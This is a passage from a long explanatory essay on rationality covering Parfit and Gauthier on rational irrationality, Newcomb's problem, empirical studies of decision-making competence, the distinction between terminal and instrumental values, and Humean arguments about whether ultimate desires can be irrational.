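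Yudkowsky's definition applies whether or not the thinker wants accuracy, so it does not depend on the outcome of this debate. Kelly's argument shows only that the standard of accuracy does not follow from the thinker's goals. So accuracy is the standard for what to believe given the evidence, and achievement is the standard for what to do, including what to investigate and whether to visit a hypnotist. Someone who accepts both standards may have to admit that the best action is to make themselves believe something irrational.

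### Rational irrationality

Acting irrationally can also help a person succeed. In a case that Parfit bases on Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, a robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children one by one if he refuses. Refusing is dangerous, but so is giving in, because the robber may kill the family to stop them from describing the getaway car. So the man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, and asks the robber to kill his children because he loves them. Threats and torture can no longer make him open the safe, so the robber can only flee.

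Taking the drug was rational, but Parfit says that what the man does under its influence is still irrational. He calls this "rational irrationality" and uses the case as a counterexample to the principle that an act cannot be irrational if it comes from a motive that was rational to acquire and would be irrational to lose.

Gauthier defended a similar principle because he wanted to show that keeping a promise can be rational even when breaking it would bring greater benefits. Trustworthy people can make agreements that benefit everyone, while people who plan to cheat often cannot hide it and get left out. Being trustworthy therefore benefits a person, and Gauthier held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that benefits the person who has it. He also applied this to the robbery, adding that the man's crazy behavior benefits him by convincing the robber.

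Parfit then changed the example so that the robber sees the man drink the drug and already knows what it does. The crazy behavior no longer serves any purpose, but the man still burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. On Gauthier's view this is rational because it comes from a state that benefits him, but Parfit finds that very hard to believe.

In another of Parfit's examples, two people on a desert island cannot deceive each other. One tries to enslave the second by threatening to set off a bomb, and the second responds by becoming someone who ignores threats. This is the best available protection, but the bomber then carelessly threatens to kill them both over a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die. He later said that people need not stick to a disposition once they know that acquiring it made their lives worse. Parfit replied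 that ignoring threats might have saved this person's life earlier, making the disposition worth acquiring overall, but that this would be an absurd reason to die for a coconut.

Gauthier could instead require that the disposition still be beneficial when the person acts. That would answer the coconut case but undermine his defense of keeping promises, because a person who can secretly break a promise no longer benefits from being trustworthy once the other side has done its part.

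The effectiveness view evaluates ways of thinking, but it does not support Gauthier about the drug, because insane thinking defeats a person's aims in almost every situation and helped here only through its effect on the robber. Trustworthiness is a harder case because it benefits people in many situations. Thorstad's solution to the regress problem, which judges a method separately from the choices it leads to, can also be used here. For people who care only about their own benefit, becoming trustworthy can be rational even though keeping some of their later promises is not.

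### Newcomb's problem and "winning"

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), Yudkowsky uses a puzzle to defend the slogan "Rational agents should WIN". A being called Omega, whose 100 predictions so far have all been right, offers someone two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1 million if Omega predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. Omega has already left, so the contents are fixed.

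If Omega is right 99 percent of the time, people who take only the opaque box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. But whatever is in the opaque box, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. Causal decision theory, which compares actions by what they cause, therefore recommends taking both.

Defenders of that theory have to explain why they end up poorer. Yudkowsky quotes an answer from Joyce, who imagines that Rachel takes the extra $1,000 while Irene refuses it and gets the million. Rachel admits that she wishes she were the type of person who refuses, but she says she is wishing for the options Irene had, not approving of Irene's choice. In her view, the million was never available to her, so $1,000 was the most she could get.

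Yudkowsky denies that Omega rewards irrationality. A being could reward people for having a certain gene, or for always picking the last option in alphabetical order, and their wealth would not be evidence of how well they chose. But Omega responds only to which boxes it expects a person to take, regardless of how they decide. Rachel could have made the same choice as Irene, and Yudkowsky thinks a rational person never envies someone merely for their choice. Rachel can reply that Omega responded to a prediction, which her choice can no longer change.

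Both sides agree that someone who can commit to taking one box before Omega makes its prediction should do so. Much like Gauthier and Parfit, they agree on the best disposition but disagree about whether to act on it.

The slogan cannot settle this, because "winning" can mean two things. People who take one box end up richer than people who take both, but people who take both end up richer than they would have been if they had taken only one, given what was in the boxes. Yudkowsky prefers the comparison between people, but that comparison can also lead to strange advice. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz criticizes a theory that Yudkowsky later developed with Nate Soares, using the example of someone who is being blackmailed and can avoid ruin by paying $1, once. The theory tells them not to pay, because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed,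 even though this person already is and refusing would ruin them.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that his argument does not decisively refute causal decision theory. In *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?*, he suggests avoiding the word "rational" in such disputes and saying instead that causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, but one would rather have a million dollars.

### Decision skill and life outcomes

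Accurate predictors and drugs that cause brief insanity are rare. If rational thinking is thinking that works, people who are good at making decisions should usually have better lives, although luck will produce many exceptions.

In 2007, Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff tested this with 360 adults from the Pittsburgh area, aged 18 to 88. The participants completed six kinds of decision task. In one, they estimated the chance that they would have a car accident in the next year and the chance that they would not, which should add up to 100 percent. In another, they said whether they would keep eating a big dessert they had ordered once they were full. Other tasks tested whether they knew the limits of their own knowledge and whether the wording of a problem changed their choice.

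Participants also reported which of 41 bad outcomes, from sunburn blisters to bankruptcy, they had experienced in the past ten years. Most outcomes counted only for people who could have experienced them. For example, missing a flight counted only for people who had taken a plane trip.

People who did better on the tasks reported fewer bad outcomes. The correlation was 0.29, according to UBC Sauder's *Adult - Decision Making Competence*, a reference page on the test, so scores accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in outcomes. The tasks correlated much more strongly (0.61) with a test of abstract reasoning, so they may simply have measured intelligence. But Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2020), in *Decision-Making Competence*, report that the link with outcomes remained after they controlled for abstract reasoning, reading comprehension, socio-economic status and demographics.

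The same team examined the outcomes one by one in *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* (2015). The higher-scoring half of the sample had lower rates of 33 of the 41 outcomes, and on average the outcomes were 7.5 percent less likely for this group. However, the group was more likely to have had over $5,000 in credit card debt and to have gotten lost while driving. Adjusting for age and socio-economic status weakened most of the links, though about three quarters still favored people with higher scores.

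The list of outcomes is an imperfect measure of whether people achieve what they value. For example, it counts divorce as a bad outcome, but divorce may be the best way out of a bad marriage. Geisler and Allwood (2015), in *Competence and Quality in Real-Life Decision Making*, compared 175 Swedish adults' scores on the list with how they saw their own lives. People who had avoided more of the bad outcomes reported fewer daily hassles (a correlation of −0.31), but were not significantly more satisfied with life (0.125). Avoiding bad outcomes may not be the same as getting what one wants, though a sample of that size could miss a modest link with satisfaction.

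*Robustness of Decision-Making Competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) used a long-running study of young people, many of whose fathers had a history of substance abuse. At age 19, 416 new participants took a youth version of the tasks, and at age 30, 214 people took the adult version. Among the 146 who took both, scores correlated at 0.50, or 0.33 after controlling for cognitive ability, so decision skill seems fairly stable. People with higher scores had lower rates of delinquency, cannabis use and early sexual activity. But most of the links with scores at age 30 were no longer statistically significant after controlling for cognitive ability, so these results support a separate effect of decision skill less strongly than the 2007 results did.

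Even the remaining links do not show that decision skill causes better outcomes. In the long-running study, mothers reported delinquency at age 14, five years before the first decision test. The skill measured at 19 could not have caused that behavior, although an earlier form of it might have. Poverty can also force people into harder decisions while giving them fewer chances to learn to decide well. Controlling for socio-economic status reduces this problem, but the 2007 study estimated status only from the organizations through which it recruited people.

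Personality may matter too. In *Cognitive reflection predicts real-life decision outcomes*, Juanchich, Dewberry and colleagues (2015) found that scores on the cognitive reflection test predicted outcomes, but didn't improve the prediction once personality and decision-making style were known. In the 2007 data, people's descriptions of their own style, such as avoiding decisions or making them on impulse, explained more of the variation in outcomes than either intelligence or performance on the decision tasks.

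An experiment that trained a randomly chosen group of people and followed both them and the untrained for years could provide better evidence about cause. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues describe a high-school history course that taught students to analyze the decisions of historical figures and improved their scores on decision tasks. But a higher score right after a course does not show that the students will later avoid debt or eviction.

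## Terminal values and instrumental values

The surveys of life outcomes counted a large credit card debt as a bad result, but someone might take on that debt to keep a business open and never regret it. To judge whether the choice worked, we need to know what the person wanted for its own sake and what they wanted, or accepted, as a means to something else.

People easily distinguish terminal from instrumental values when they make plans. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky describes someone who wants chocolate and pockets their car keys to drive to the supermarket. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, they take the keys out again. They wanted the keys so they could drive to get chocolate, so they no longer want the keys or the drive. Yudkowsky says people get confused when they discuss ends and means in the abstract, partly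 because English uses the same word, "want", for both.

### A definition and a counterexample

Yudkowsky first defines the two terms with the example of a man whose sister has deadly pneumonia. An instrumental value is something a person wants only because of the consequences they expect from it. The man wants to give his sister penicillin because he expects it to cure her, and if he expected it to kill her, he would try just as hard to keep it from her. A terminal value is something a person wants regardless of its consequences. The man's desire for his sister to live doesn't depend on anything he expects to happen afterward.

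The second definition fails if saving her would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. The man would grieve but withhold the penicillin, so his wish to save her seems to depend on its consequences. By this definition, her survival was never a terminal value, which absurdly implies that he wanted her to live only because he believed the Earth would be safe.

Consequences can be the reason for wanting something, or they can outweigh its value. Suppose the man gains 1 unit of utility if his sister recovers and loses 1,000 if the Earth is destroyed.

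| Outcome | Sister | Earth | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| She recovers and the Earth survives | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| She dies and the Earth survives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She recovers and the Earth is destroyed | 1 | −1,000 | −999 |
| She dies and the Earth is destroyed | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

Her recovery adds 1 whether or not the Earth survives. The man withholds the penicillin because 0 is better than −999, but if the Earth were doomed anyway, he would still prefer that she recover first. A better definition is that a terminal value counts in its own right toward the utility of an outcome. Something has instrumental value when a person expects it to lead to something else that counts. The same thing can have both kinds of value, as running does for someone who enjoys it and also wants a healthy heart.

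### The penicillin model

Yudkowsky makes the distinction precise with a simple decision model, which consists of the possible outcomes, the possible actions, a utility for each outcome, and the probability of each outcome given each action. The sister's survival has a utility of 1 and her death 0. Her chance of survival is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. Giving her penicillin therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, compared with 0.3 for withholding it.

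Suppose the man comes to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia and that avoiding penicillin cures it, which swaps the two probabilities.

| The man's belief | Expected utility of giving penicillin | Expected utility of withholding it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin cures pneumonia | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Penicillin causes pneumonia | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.6 |

The difference in the last column measures the instrumental value of penicillin to him. It reverses when his belief reverses, but the utilities of his sister's survival and death stay at 1 and 0.

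In this model, outcomes have utilities and actions have expected utilities. Both are numbers, but they are not interchangeable. Yudkowsky compares them to two data types in a programming language that has no way to convert one into the other.

Instrumental values depend on beliefs, so people can be factually wrong about them. If the sister's pneumonia comes from a virus, penicillin will not cure it, and the man's wish to give it to her is a mistake by his own standards. His wish for her to live does not rest on such a prediction. Whether a terminal value can be mistaken in some other way is a separate question.

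### A shortcut in planning

Strictly speaking, the model has no place for instrumental values. Each action leads directly to an outcome, and the man could choose correctly without thinking of penicillin as good. Instrumental values become useful when a plan has many steps. If a trip to buy chocolate has five steps with ten options at each, there are 100,000 possible sequences to compare. But being at the supermarket usually leads to chocolate however one gets there, so a planner can treat getting to the supermarket as a goal and work backward from it, step by step, to the car keys. This way, the planner considers only about 50 options.

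This shortcut works only while the step still leads to the goal. Getting into the car is normally a step toward chocolate, but not if the person gets in by ripping off the door with a steam shovel. In such cases, Yudkowsky advises dropping the shortcut and working out the expected utility of the action itself. Gloor's *Means and Ends* (2015) gives similar advice about goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants to be healthy may reasonably aim for a lower weight, because weight is easier to track than health. But they should stop counting weight loss as progress if they are losing weight because they are ill.

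A creature whose only terminal value was having as many descendants as possible would still eat, because it would need to live long enough to have them. People likewise open car doors without valuing open car doors for their own sake. Those who forget that instrumental values are shortcuts can reach strange conclusions, such as that the creature would starve because it would not value food.

Another mistake is to add instrumental values to the terminal value they serve. Suppose eating the chocolate is worth 5 to someone who needs both the keys and the drive to get it. The keys and the drive are each worth 5 as well, because losing either would mean losing the chocolate, but the whole trip is worth 5, not 15.

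### Whether everyone is really selfish

The model is also useful for examining an old argument that people care only about their own states of mind. On this view, a mother who helps her son wants to believe that he is doing well, because the belief makes her happy. Yudkowsky imagines someone objecting that a mother might die pushing her son out of the path of a truck, which would not make her happy. The philosopher defending the view replies that she acted because of the importance she attached to that decision.

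This answer replaces a claim about the utilities of outcomes with one about the expected utility of the mother's action. The original claim implied that she would be indifferent between any two futures in which she felt the same. In the model, everyone chooses the action with the highest expected utility, including someone who cares only about other people. The fact that she chose what she valued most therefore doesn't show whether she valued her own happiness or her son's life.

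The mother has to imagine her son alive in order to choose, which also causes confusion because the imagining happens in her own mind. But she is imagining her son, not her thoughts about him. Similarly, a recipe consists of words, but a cook who follows it makes a cake.

A defender of the selfish view could better reply that the mother may expect a lifetime of grief if her son dies, and may prefer her own death to that. The truck example doesn't rule this out, because saving her son also spares her the grief. Suppose instead that she must choose between a hypnotist like the one Parfit imagined, who would permanently convince her that her son is safe, and a rescuer, who would save him on condition that she always believes he died. If only her state of mind matters to her, she should choose the hypnotist. Many parents would say they would choose the rescuer, though they might not do so if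 they actually faced the choice. The selfish view could therefore still be true of some people, but it is a claim about what they want, and it needs evidence.

### Intrinsic value

Philosophers often use "intrinsic value" for what Yudkowsky calls terminal value. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that this conflates two questions: whether people value a thing for its own sake or for the sake of something else, and whether its value comes from the thing itself or from another source. According to Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, philosophers traditionally treated the questions as equivalent, reasoning that people who want a thing for its own sake must be responding to its internal properties, not its connections with other things.

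People can value something for its own sake even when its value depends on its connection to something else. The philosopher Shelly Kagan's example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. A collector may value the pen for its own sake, with no plan to write with it or sell it. But its value comes from its history, since an identical pen that Lincoln never touched would be worth little to the collector. Mementos are similar. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) points out that they connect people to someone they care about, and people can value that connection without wanting it for any further purpose.

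Some philosophers would reply that the collector really values a fact, such as the fact that Lincoln's pen still exists. On this view, the history is part of the thing valued, so the thing's value is intrinsic after all. The dispute makes little difference to understanding the collector's choices, because on both accounts the collector wants to keep the pen for no further purpose.

The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing whether something has intrinsic value by imagining it existing in total isolation and asking whether it would still be good. This test can miss terminal values. A collector may value a pen for its own sake because of its connection with Lincoln, but a pen alone in an empty universe has no such connection, so it would fail the test.

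Moore was also asking what is good, while the penicillin model describes what a particular person wants. A sadist may want other people to suffer for its own sake. Their suffering is then one of the sadist's terminal values, but it doesn't follow that suffering is good.

### Parts of an end

Part of an end is also easy to mistake for a means to it. Someone who wants to hear a symphony buys a ticket as a means, and would be just as happy to get in for free. But hearing the first movement is part of hearing the symphony, so nobody could hear the whole symphony without it.

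Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), used this distinction to defend the view that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end. He granted that people also desire music, health and virtue for themselves, but held that this is no objection because these things are parts of happiness rather than means to it. He said the same of money, which is valuable only for what it buys but which some people come to love for itself.

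In *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore attacked Mill's last step, the claim that money desired for itself becomes part of happiness. Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and coins cannot be part of a feeling. Moore accused him of blurring the line between a means and a part to hide this contradiction. If Mill had answered that the pleasure of owning the coins is the part of happiness, the coins would be a means to that pleasure, and the miser would not desire them for themselves. To keep his claim about money, Mill would need to let happiness include more than feelings.

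### Rokeach's two lists

Psychologists may use these words differently because of a widely used questionnaire by Milton Rokeach. In the 1973 version, people rank 18 "terminal" values and 18 "instrumental" values by their importance as guiding principles. Oyserman (2015), in *Values, Psychology of*, describes these values as preferred end states and preferred ways of behaving. *Values Theory and Research* lists freedom, equality and salvation among the terminal values, and politeness, honesty and obedience among the instrumental values.

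Rokeach's student Charles Hollen explains the theory behind the lists in his 1967 thesis, *The Stability of Values and Value Systems*. He says that ways of behaving serve end states, but that no way of behaving serves only one. Honesty, for example, might serve friendship, salvation or both.

The lists therefore sort values by what kind of thing they are, while Yudkowsky's distinction depends on why a particular person wants them. Honesty is on Rokeach's instrumental list, but it is a terminal value in Yudkowsky's sense for someone who would refuse to lie even if no good could come of the truth. "A comfortable life" is on the terminal list, but a novelist may want comfort mainly so they can write.

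### How to tell the two kinds apart

One test is to imagine that something lacks an expected consequence, with everything else the same, and ask whether one would still want it. Someone who eats spinach for their health can ask whether they would still eat it if it had no health benefits. Gloor applies the test to biodiversity, which people may value because it keeps ecosystems stable or advances science. To find out whether they also value it for itself, they can imagine a rare rodent species that affects neither, and ask whether its extinction would still matter to them.

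Another method is to keep asking why. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person says that helping others is good because it meets their needs, which is good because it brings them pleasure, and that pleasure just is good. It is easy to stop too early. Someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may take a moment to notice that they want less crime for the sake of people's lives and happiness. JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek add, in the wiki entry *Terminal Value*, that people sometimes call a goal terminal only relative to the step before it. In their example, a student gets good grades to get a job. The job is the end of that plan, but the student probably wants it for other reasons too.

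One way to test whether people value something for itself is to imagine it without one of its consequences. This test can mistake a terminal value for an instrumental one, or the reverse. Suppose a chess player would quit if the game stopped being fun. Korsgaard warns against inferring that chess is only a means to fun. Enjoyment may be a condition under which the player values chess for itself, in which case an equally enjoyable card game would not fully replace it. She makes a similar point about beautiful tools, which people may value for their own sake but only while the tools are useful.

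The desire can also remain for the wrong reason. A person thinking about the rodent may still suspect that it matters to the ecosystem, even though the example stipulates that it doesn't. Or the feeling may outlast the belief behind it, just as the man in Hume's iron cage trembles with fear although he knows he is safe.

Introspection is no more reliable. Yudkowsky notes that "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" do not feel different the way sight and sound do, and that people probably do not remember how they acquired most of their values. Wilson and Schooler's experiments suggested that people do not fully know why they like a particular jam. Oyserman adds that people asked about their values may give the answers they think the questioner will approve of.

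Hollen tested how stable such answers are by having psychology students rank Rokeach's values twice, seven weeks apart. Values ranked near the top or bottom kept their positions better than those in between. Adding short definitions to clarify the items made the rankings less stable. Hollen attributed most of the changes to the questionnaire, so they do not show that the students' values had changed.

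The philosopher John Dewey thought that actions are better evidence of what people value than words. In a passage McDonald quotes, he measures how much people value an end by the care they take over the means to it. This measure can show that someone who praises friendship but never calls a friend doesn't value it much. It is less helpful for telling terminal values from instrumental ones, because people may take just as much care over an end that is only a step toward something else.

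### Disagreements about facts and about ends

Two people can disagree about a policy because they expect different consequences or because they want different things. If both want less crime, but one thinks banning guns will reduce it and the other thinks a ban will increase it, evidence about the effects of bans could settle the matter. Yudkowsky doubts that the two sides in arguments about female circumcision share the goal of treating women fairly or making them happy and disagree only about how to achieve it.

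Angry people often mistake a disagreement about facts for one about terminal values. Each side in the gun debate may conclude that the other does not care whether people die, although hardly anyone wants more murders.

Many real disputes involve both facts and values. An opponent of the ban may want less crime and also value freedom, either for itself or for what it leads to. One way to separate the two kinds of disagreement is to ask each side what they would support if the other side were right about the facts. An opponent who would accept the ban if it clearly reduced crime disagrees with its supporters about the facts, while one who would still oppose it has another value at stake or weighs the same values differently.

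### Means that become ends

An instrumental value can become terminal, as with Mill's miser, who first wanted money for what it could buy and now wants to keep it even as his desire for those things fades. Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that adult motives in general develop this way. A man goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a wealthy banker, and still longs for the sea. A student takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and becomes absorbed in the subject for life. Allport held that such motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, much as a tree no longer depends on its seed.

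The psychologist William McDougall objected that if habits could turn into motives, the most practiced habits should be the strongest motives. Yet adults who have walked and dressed themselves for decades rarely do either for its own sake. Allport replied that only unfinished skills provide their own motivation. A child who is learning to walk walks for the sake of walking, and nobody finishes learning about art or science. This explains the student better than the banker, because it is unclear what skill the banker left unfinished at sea.

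This shows that a value can change from a means to an end or the reverse, and that its origin does not reveal which it is now. It does not show that means and ends are the same. The banker still longs for the sea though he no longer needs it to earn a living, so his longing passes the test of taking away the consequence.

It is harder to tell a new end from a mistake. Allport mentions businessmen who have long been financially secure but work themselves into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, to carry on their plans. Such a man may love building the business enough to accept poverty for it. He may believe, wrongly, that his family still needs the money. Or he may continue out of habit, like the rats Allport describes that kept taking a long and difficult path to their goal for a time after they had learned an easier one. Mill observed that people often continue from habit to do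 what they no longer desire for itself. If the businessman would be relieved to learn that his family is secure and he can stop, the business was probably not an end for him.

### Dewey's objection

Dewey thought it irrational to settle on an end before looking at the means. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy*, a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to cross it is narrow, she has poor balance, and a bear on the other side looks hungry. She decides that getting to the lake is less attractive than she had thought. Dewey concluded that people judge ends and means together, without fixing the value of either first.

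The penicillin model can account for the ditch because it assigns utilities to whole outcomes, and being at the lake with a broken leg is a different outcome from being there unhurt. The walker can value the lake as much as before and still turn back, just as the man who lets his sister die to save the Earth still values her life.

In a more difficult example of Dewey's, a man who usually buys cheap, durable suits needs one for job interviews. Part of his new interest in style is instrumental, because a stylish suit may help him get the job. But he also expects to care more about style once he is richer, and he has to decide how much weight to give a taste he does not yet have. Dewey held that people often work out such weights while choosing. The man can use the model to decide what to do once he has settled on his utilities, but not to decide how he should settle on them.

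The usual objection to Dewey is that if everything is valuable only as a means, there is nothing for the means to lead to. He answered that in any decision a person simply holds some things dear, but can question them on another occasion. This answer is compatible with a distinction between terminal and instrumental values at a given time, and rules out only a list of ends that nobody may ever revise.

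Monroe Beardsley argued that nothing has intrinsic value, partly because we could never know that anything had it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that something can have a value we cannot know about. Even if nothing is good in itself, people can still want things for their own sake.

Dewey was right that the same activity can be both a means and an end. In *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), he argues that students who have never enjoyed arithmetic for itself will be less able to use it for other purposes. But some means never become part of the end. The man with the sick sister does not come to value the injection for itself, and would gladly skip it if she could recover without it.

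### Values that are hard to replace

The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that people have terminal values at all, and compares the idea to a mistake someone could make about evolution. Suppose a biologist divided genes into "instrumental" ones, which help an organism reproduce, and "terminal" ones, which the others exist to pass on. The genes for chlorophyll in plants might look terminal, because they hardly ever change while other genes evolve in ways that help pass them on. The theory would make some correct predictions. But chlorophyll genes persist because they evolved early and many later genes came to depend on them, so replacing them would now disrupt too much, not because they are the purpose of the plant.

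Ngo thinks human values develop in a similar way. Children start with a few simple goals and find strategies for achieving them. These strategies become goals themselves, which lead to further strategies. On this account, one can describe each of a person's goals by how much it influences the others and how easily the person could replace it, without calling any of them terminal.

One reply is that terminal and instrumental goals respond differently to new information. A person who eats spinach only for their health will stop if they learn that it doesn't help. A person who loves chocolate and learns that it is unhealthy may eat less of it, but still likes the taste. An instrumental goal can still be hard to replace. Someone with a chronic illness may have organized their whole life around a drug and still want it only for its effects.

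Ngo's account also seems to leave out some common experiences. Many people do a job for decades without coming to love it, so strategies do not always turn into goals. Other people fall in love with an activity the first time they try it, before it has served any purpose.

Ngo can answer that strategies take on some value of their own, even if they never matter as much as the goals they serve. He compares this to a company, which cannot hire people without giving them some influence over its culture. This is plausible, and it suggests that the difference between terminal and instrumental value is often a matter of degree. Suppose a journalist who writes five days a week wins the lottery. If she never writes again, she was probably writing for the money. But if she still writes two days a week, unpaid and unread, writing was partly an end for her, even if she took it up to pay the rent.

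## Whether an ultimate goal can be irrational

The man with the sick sister would be making a mistake if he gave her penicillin for a virus. It is harder to identify a mistake in his wanting her to live, or in someone else's wanting her to die. The Humean view holds that neither desire is a mistake, because no ultimate end is irrational in itself. The moderate version adds that a person's preferences must be consistent with one another.

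### Hume's argument

Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), set out to show that reason can neither cause an action by itself nor oppose a "passion", his word for desires and emotions. His argument about unreasonable desires has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Reason judges only whether something is true or false.
2. Only something that represents the world, as a belief does, can be true or false.
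3. Desires do not represent anything.
4. So no desire is contrary to reason in itself.

Hume allowed that people call a desire unreasonable when it rests on something that doesn't exist or leads them to choose means that won't work. Both cases involve a false belief, and he held that, strictly speaking, only the belief is unreasonable. Someone who longs for a fruit because they think it is delicious will stop wanting it once they are convinced it isn't. Where no belief is false, Hume thought, a desire cannot be contrary to reason. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world ...", or to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger the slightest discomfort.

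People often feel that their reason is fighting a desire. Hume thought they were mistaking calm desires, such as the love of life or kindness to children, for reason, because reasoning also feels calm. On his account, someone who turns down a third drink for the sake of their health wants to be healthy more than they want the drink. The same confusion may be part of why people picture a rational person as unemotional.

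Hume also argued that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt, and the total would not move him if he cared about nothing it affected. Hume concluded that if reason cannot start an action, it cannot stop one either, because that would take an opposing impulse. Even if he is right about what causes people to act, a desire that reasoning did not produce and cannot remove might still be irrational. Parfit gives the example of a claustrophobic person who knows that a small room is safe but desperately wants to leave it. He says the desire may be irrational, though the person still has a reason to leave because staying is so unpleasant.

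The third premise needs some revision. Hume claimed that his anger no more refers to anything beyond itself than being thirsty or over five feet tall does. But people are usually angry at someone about something, and a desire is always a desire for something. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe compared a shopper's shopping list with the list made by a detective who follows the shopper and writes down every purchase. Both lists are about groceries, but if both include milk and the shopper bought none, only the detective's list is wrong. The shopper has just failed to follow the shopping list. Desires resemble the shopping list, so they can be about the world without being true or false.

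The first premise is the weakest. Parfit objects that people have reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing, so reasoning is not only about what is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a case by the philosopher John Broome that supports Parfit. A man in a burning hotel intends to live and knows that the window is his only escape, yet he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. He is clearly irrational, even though none of his beliefs is false.

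People can also act on a false belief without being irrational. Parfit (2001) imagines someone who jumps into a canal because they wrongly believe their hotel is on fire. They have no reason to jump, but jumping may be rational given what they believe.

Hume's premises therefore rule out too much. If reason judges only truth and falsehood, it cannot criticize the man on the windowsill, and it cannot judge anyone's choice of means any more than their ends. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, remarks that Hume seems not to have been a Humean. Anyone who wants to keep Hume's conclusion about ends has to let reason judge how beliefs, desires and intentions fit together, and then explain why it can judge nothing more about ends.

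### Different claims under Hume's name

Philosophers also call several other claims "Humean". One is that people have reason to do only what would satisfy their desires. Another is that people can deliberate about how to reach their ultimate ends, but not about which ultimate ends are worth having. A third is that the only inconsistency in practical matters is to intend an end and believe that one must intend a certain means to it, but not intend that means.

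The claim about inconsistency is the hardest to defend. Someone who intends to spend all of Saturday in Paris and all of Saturday in Rome is also inconsistent, and so, it seems, is someone who believes they ought to apologize but refuses to intend to. A moderate Humean can accept both examples, because they concern whether a person's attitudes fit together. But Broome argues that the moderate view is unstable, because nobody can check preferences for consistency without first judging some of them irrational.

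The claim about reasons differs from Hume's own position. If a man ruins himself to spare a stranger some slight discomfort, against his own strongest desires, he has acted against reason by the desire-based standard, but Hume denied this. *'Humean' Rationality, Morality, and Reasons for Action* (1988) argues that a Humean does not have to hold that all reasons come from desires. Parfit, conversely, thinks one can accept that reasons usually depend on desires while holding that some desires are irrational and provide no reasons.

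Being consistent is different from having a good reason. Suppose a woman wants a gin and tonic and mixes one from a bottle that she believes contains gin but that actually contains petrol. Her intention to drink it fits her desire and her belief, yet she has no good reason to drink it. Humeans and their critics can agree on this because the drink would frustrate her own desire.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war. He knows that pressing a certain button will start one and that nothing else will, so he intends to press it. His beliefs are accurate and his intention fits them. If reasons come only from a person's desires, he ought to press the button, but if they come from what is valuable, he presumably has no good reason to, even though he is consistent.

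Someone can therefore hold that rationality requires only consistency among ends without recommending that the madman press the button. Calling him instrumentally rational means that he is good at getting what he wants, which makes him dangerous. A Humean can also call his desire monstrous while denying that it is irrational.

This disagreement is partly about the word "irrational", which Parfit uses for anything "open to rational criticism", even mildly. But it is also about whether everyone has reason to care about certain things, whatever they want.

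### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Parfit does not think strange desires are usually irrational. He calls the wish for parsley on the moon "an excellent whim", and says nobody is irrational for loving cold showers or hating the sound of squeaking chalk. His clearest examples of irrational desires are about when or where suffering occurs.

In Parfit's best-known example, a man cares about pleasure and pain in the usual way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. Offered mild pain on Wednesday or agony on Tuesday, he chooses the agony. He knows that once Tuesday arrives he will mind the pain as much as anyone would, that the person in agony will be himself, and that "Tuesday" is only a name on a calendar. None of his beliefs is false, so on Hume's view his preference cannot be unreasonable. Parfit answers that the man prefers the worse of two pains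 for no reason, and that this is irrational.

A moderate Humean could try to explain what is wrong with the man by pointing to his inconsistency over time. On Monday he arranges an agonizing operation, and on Tuesday he would pay a great deal to cancel it. Testing this explanation requires someone whose preferences stay the same from day to day. *Rationality and Time Bias* (Podgorski, 2025) describes such a person, Garfield, who hates pain on Mondays even though pain feels the same to him every day. He would rather have an operation without anesthetic next Tuesday than with anesthetic next Monday. He cares about past Mondays too, and is glad to learn that a painful childhood accident happened on a Tuesday instead.

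Podgorski sets out the case against Garfield as follows:

1. A rational person's preferences do not depend on arbitrary differences, meaning differences that give no reason to prefer one thing to another.
2. The day of the week on which a pain occurs is an arbitrary difference.
3. Garfield's preferences depend on the day of the week.
4. So Garfield's preferences are irrational.

The first premise does not imply that it is irrational to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. People with this preference enjoy the taste of chocolate more, which is a reason to choose it, whereas Garfield suffers no more on Mondays than on other days.

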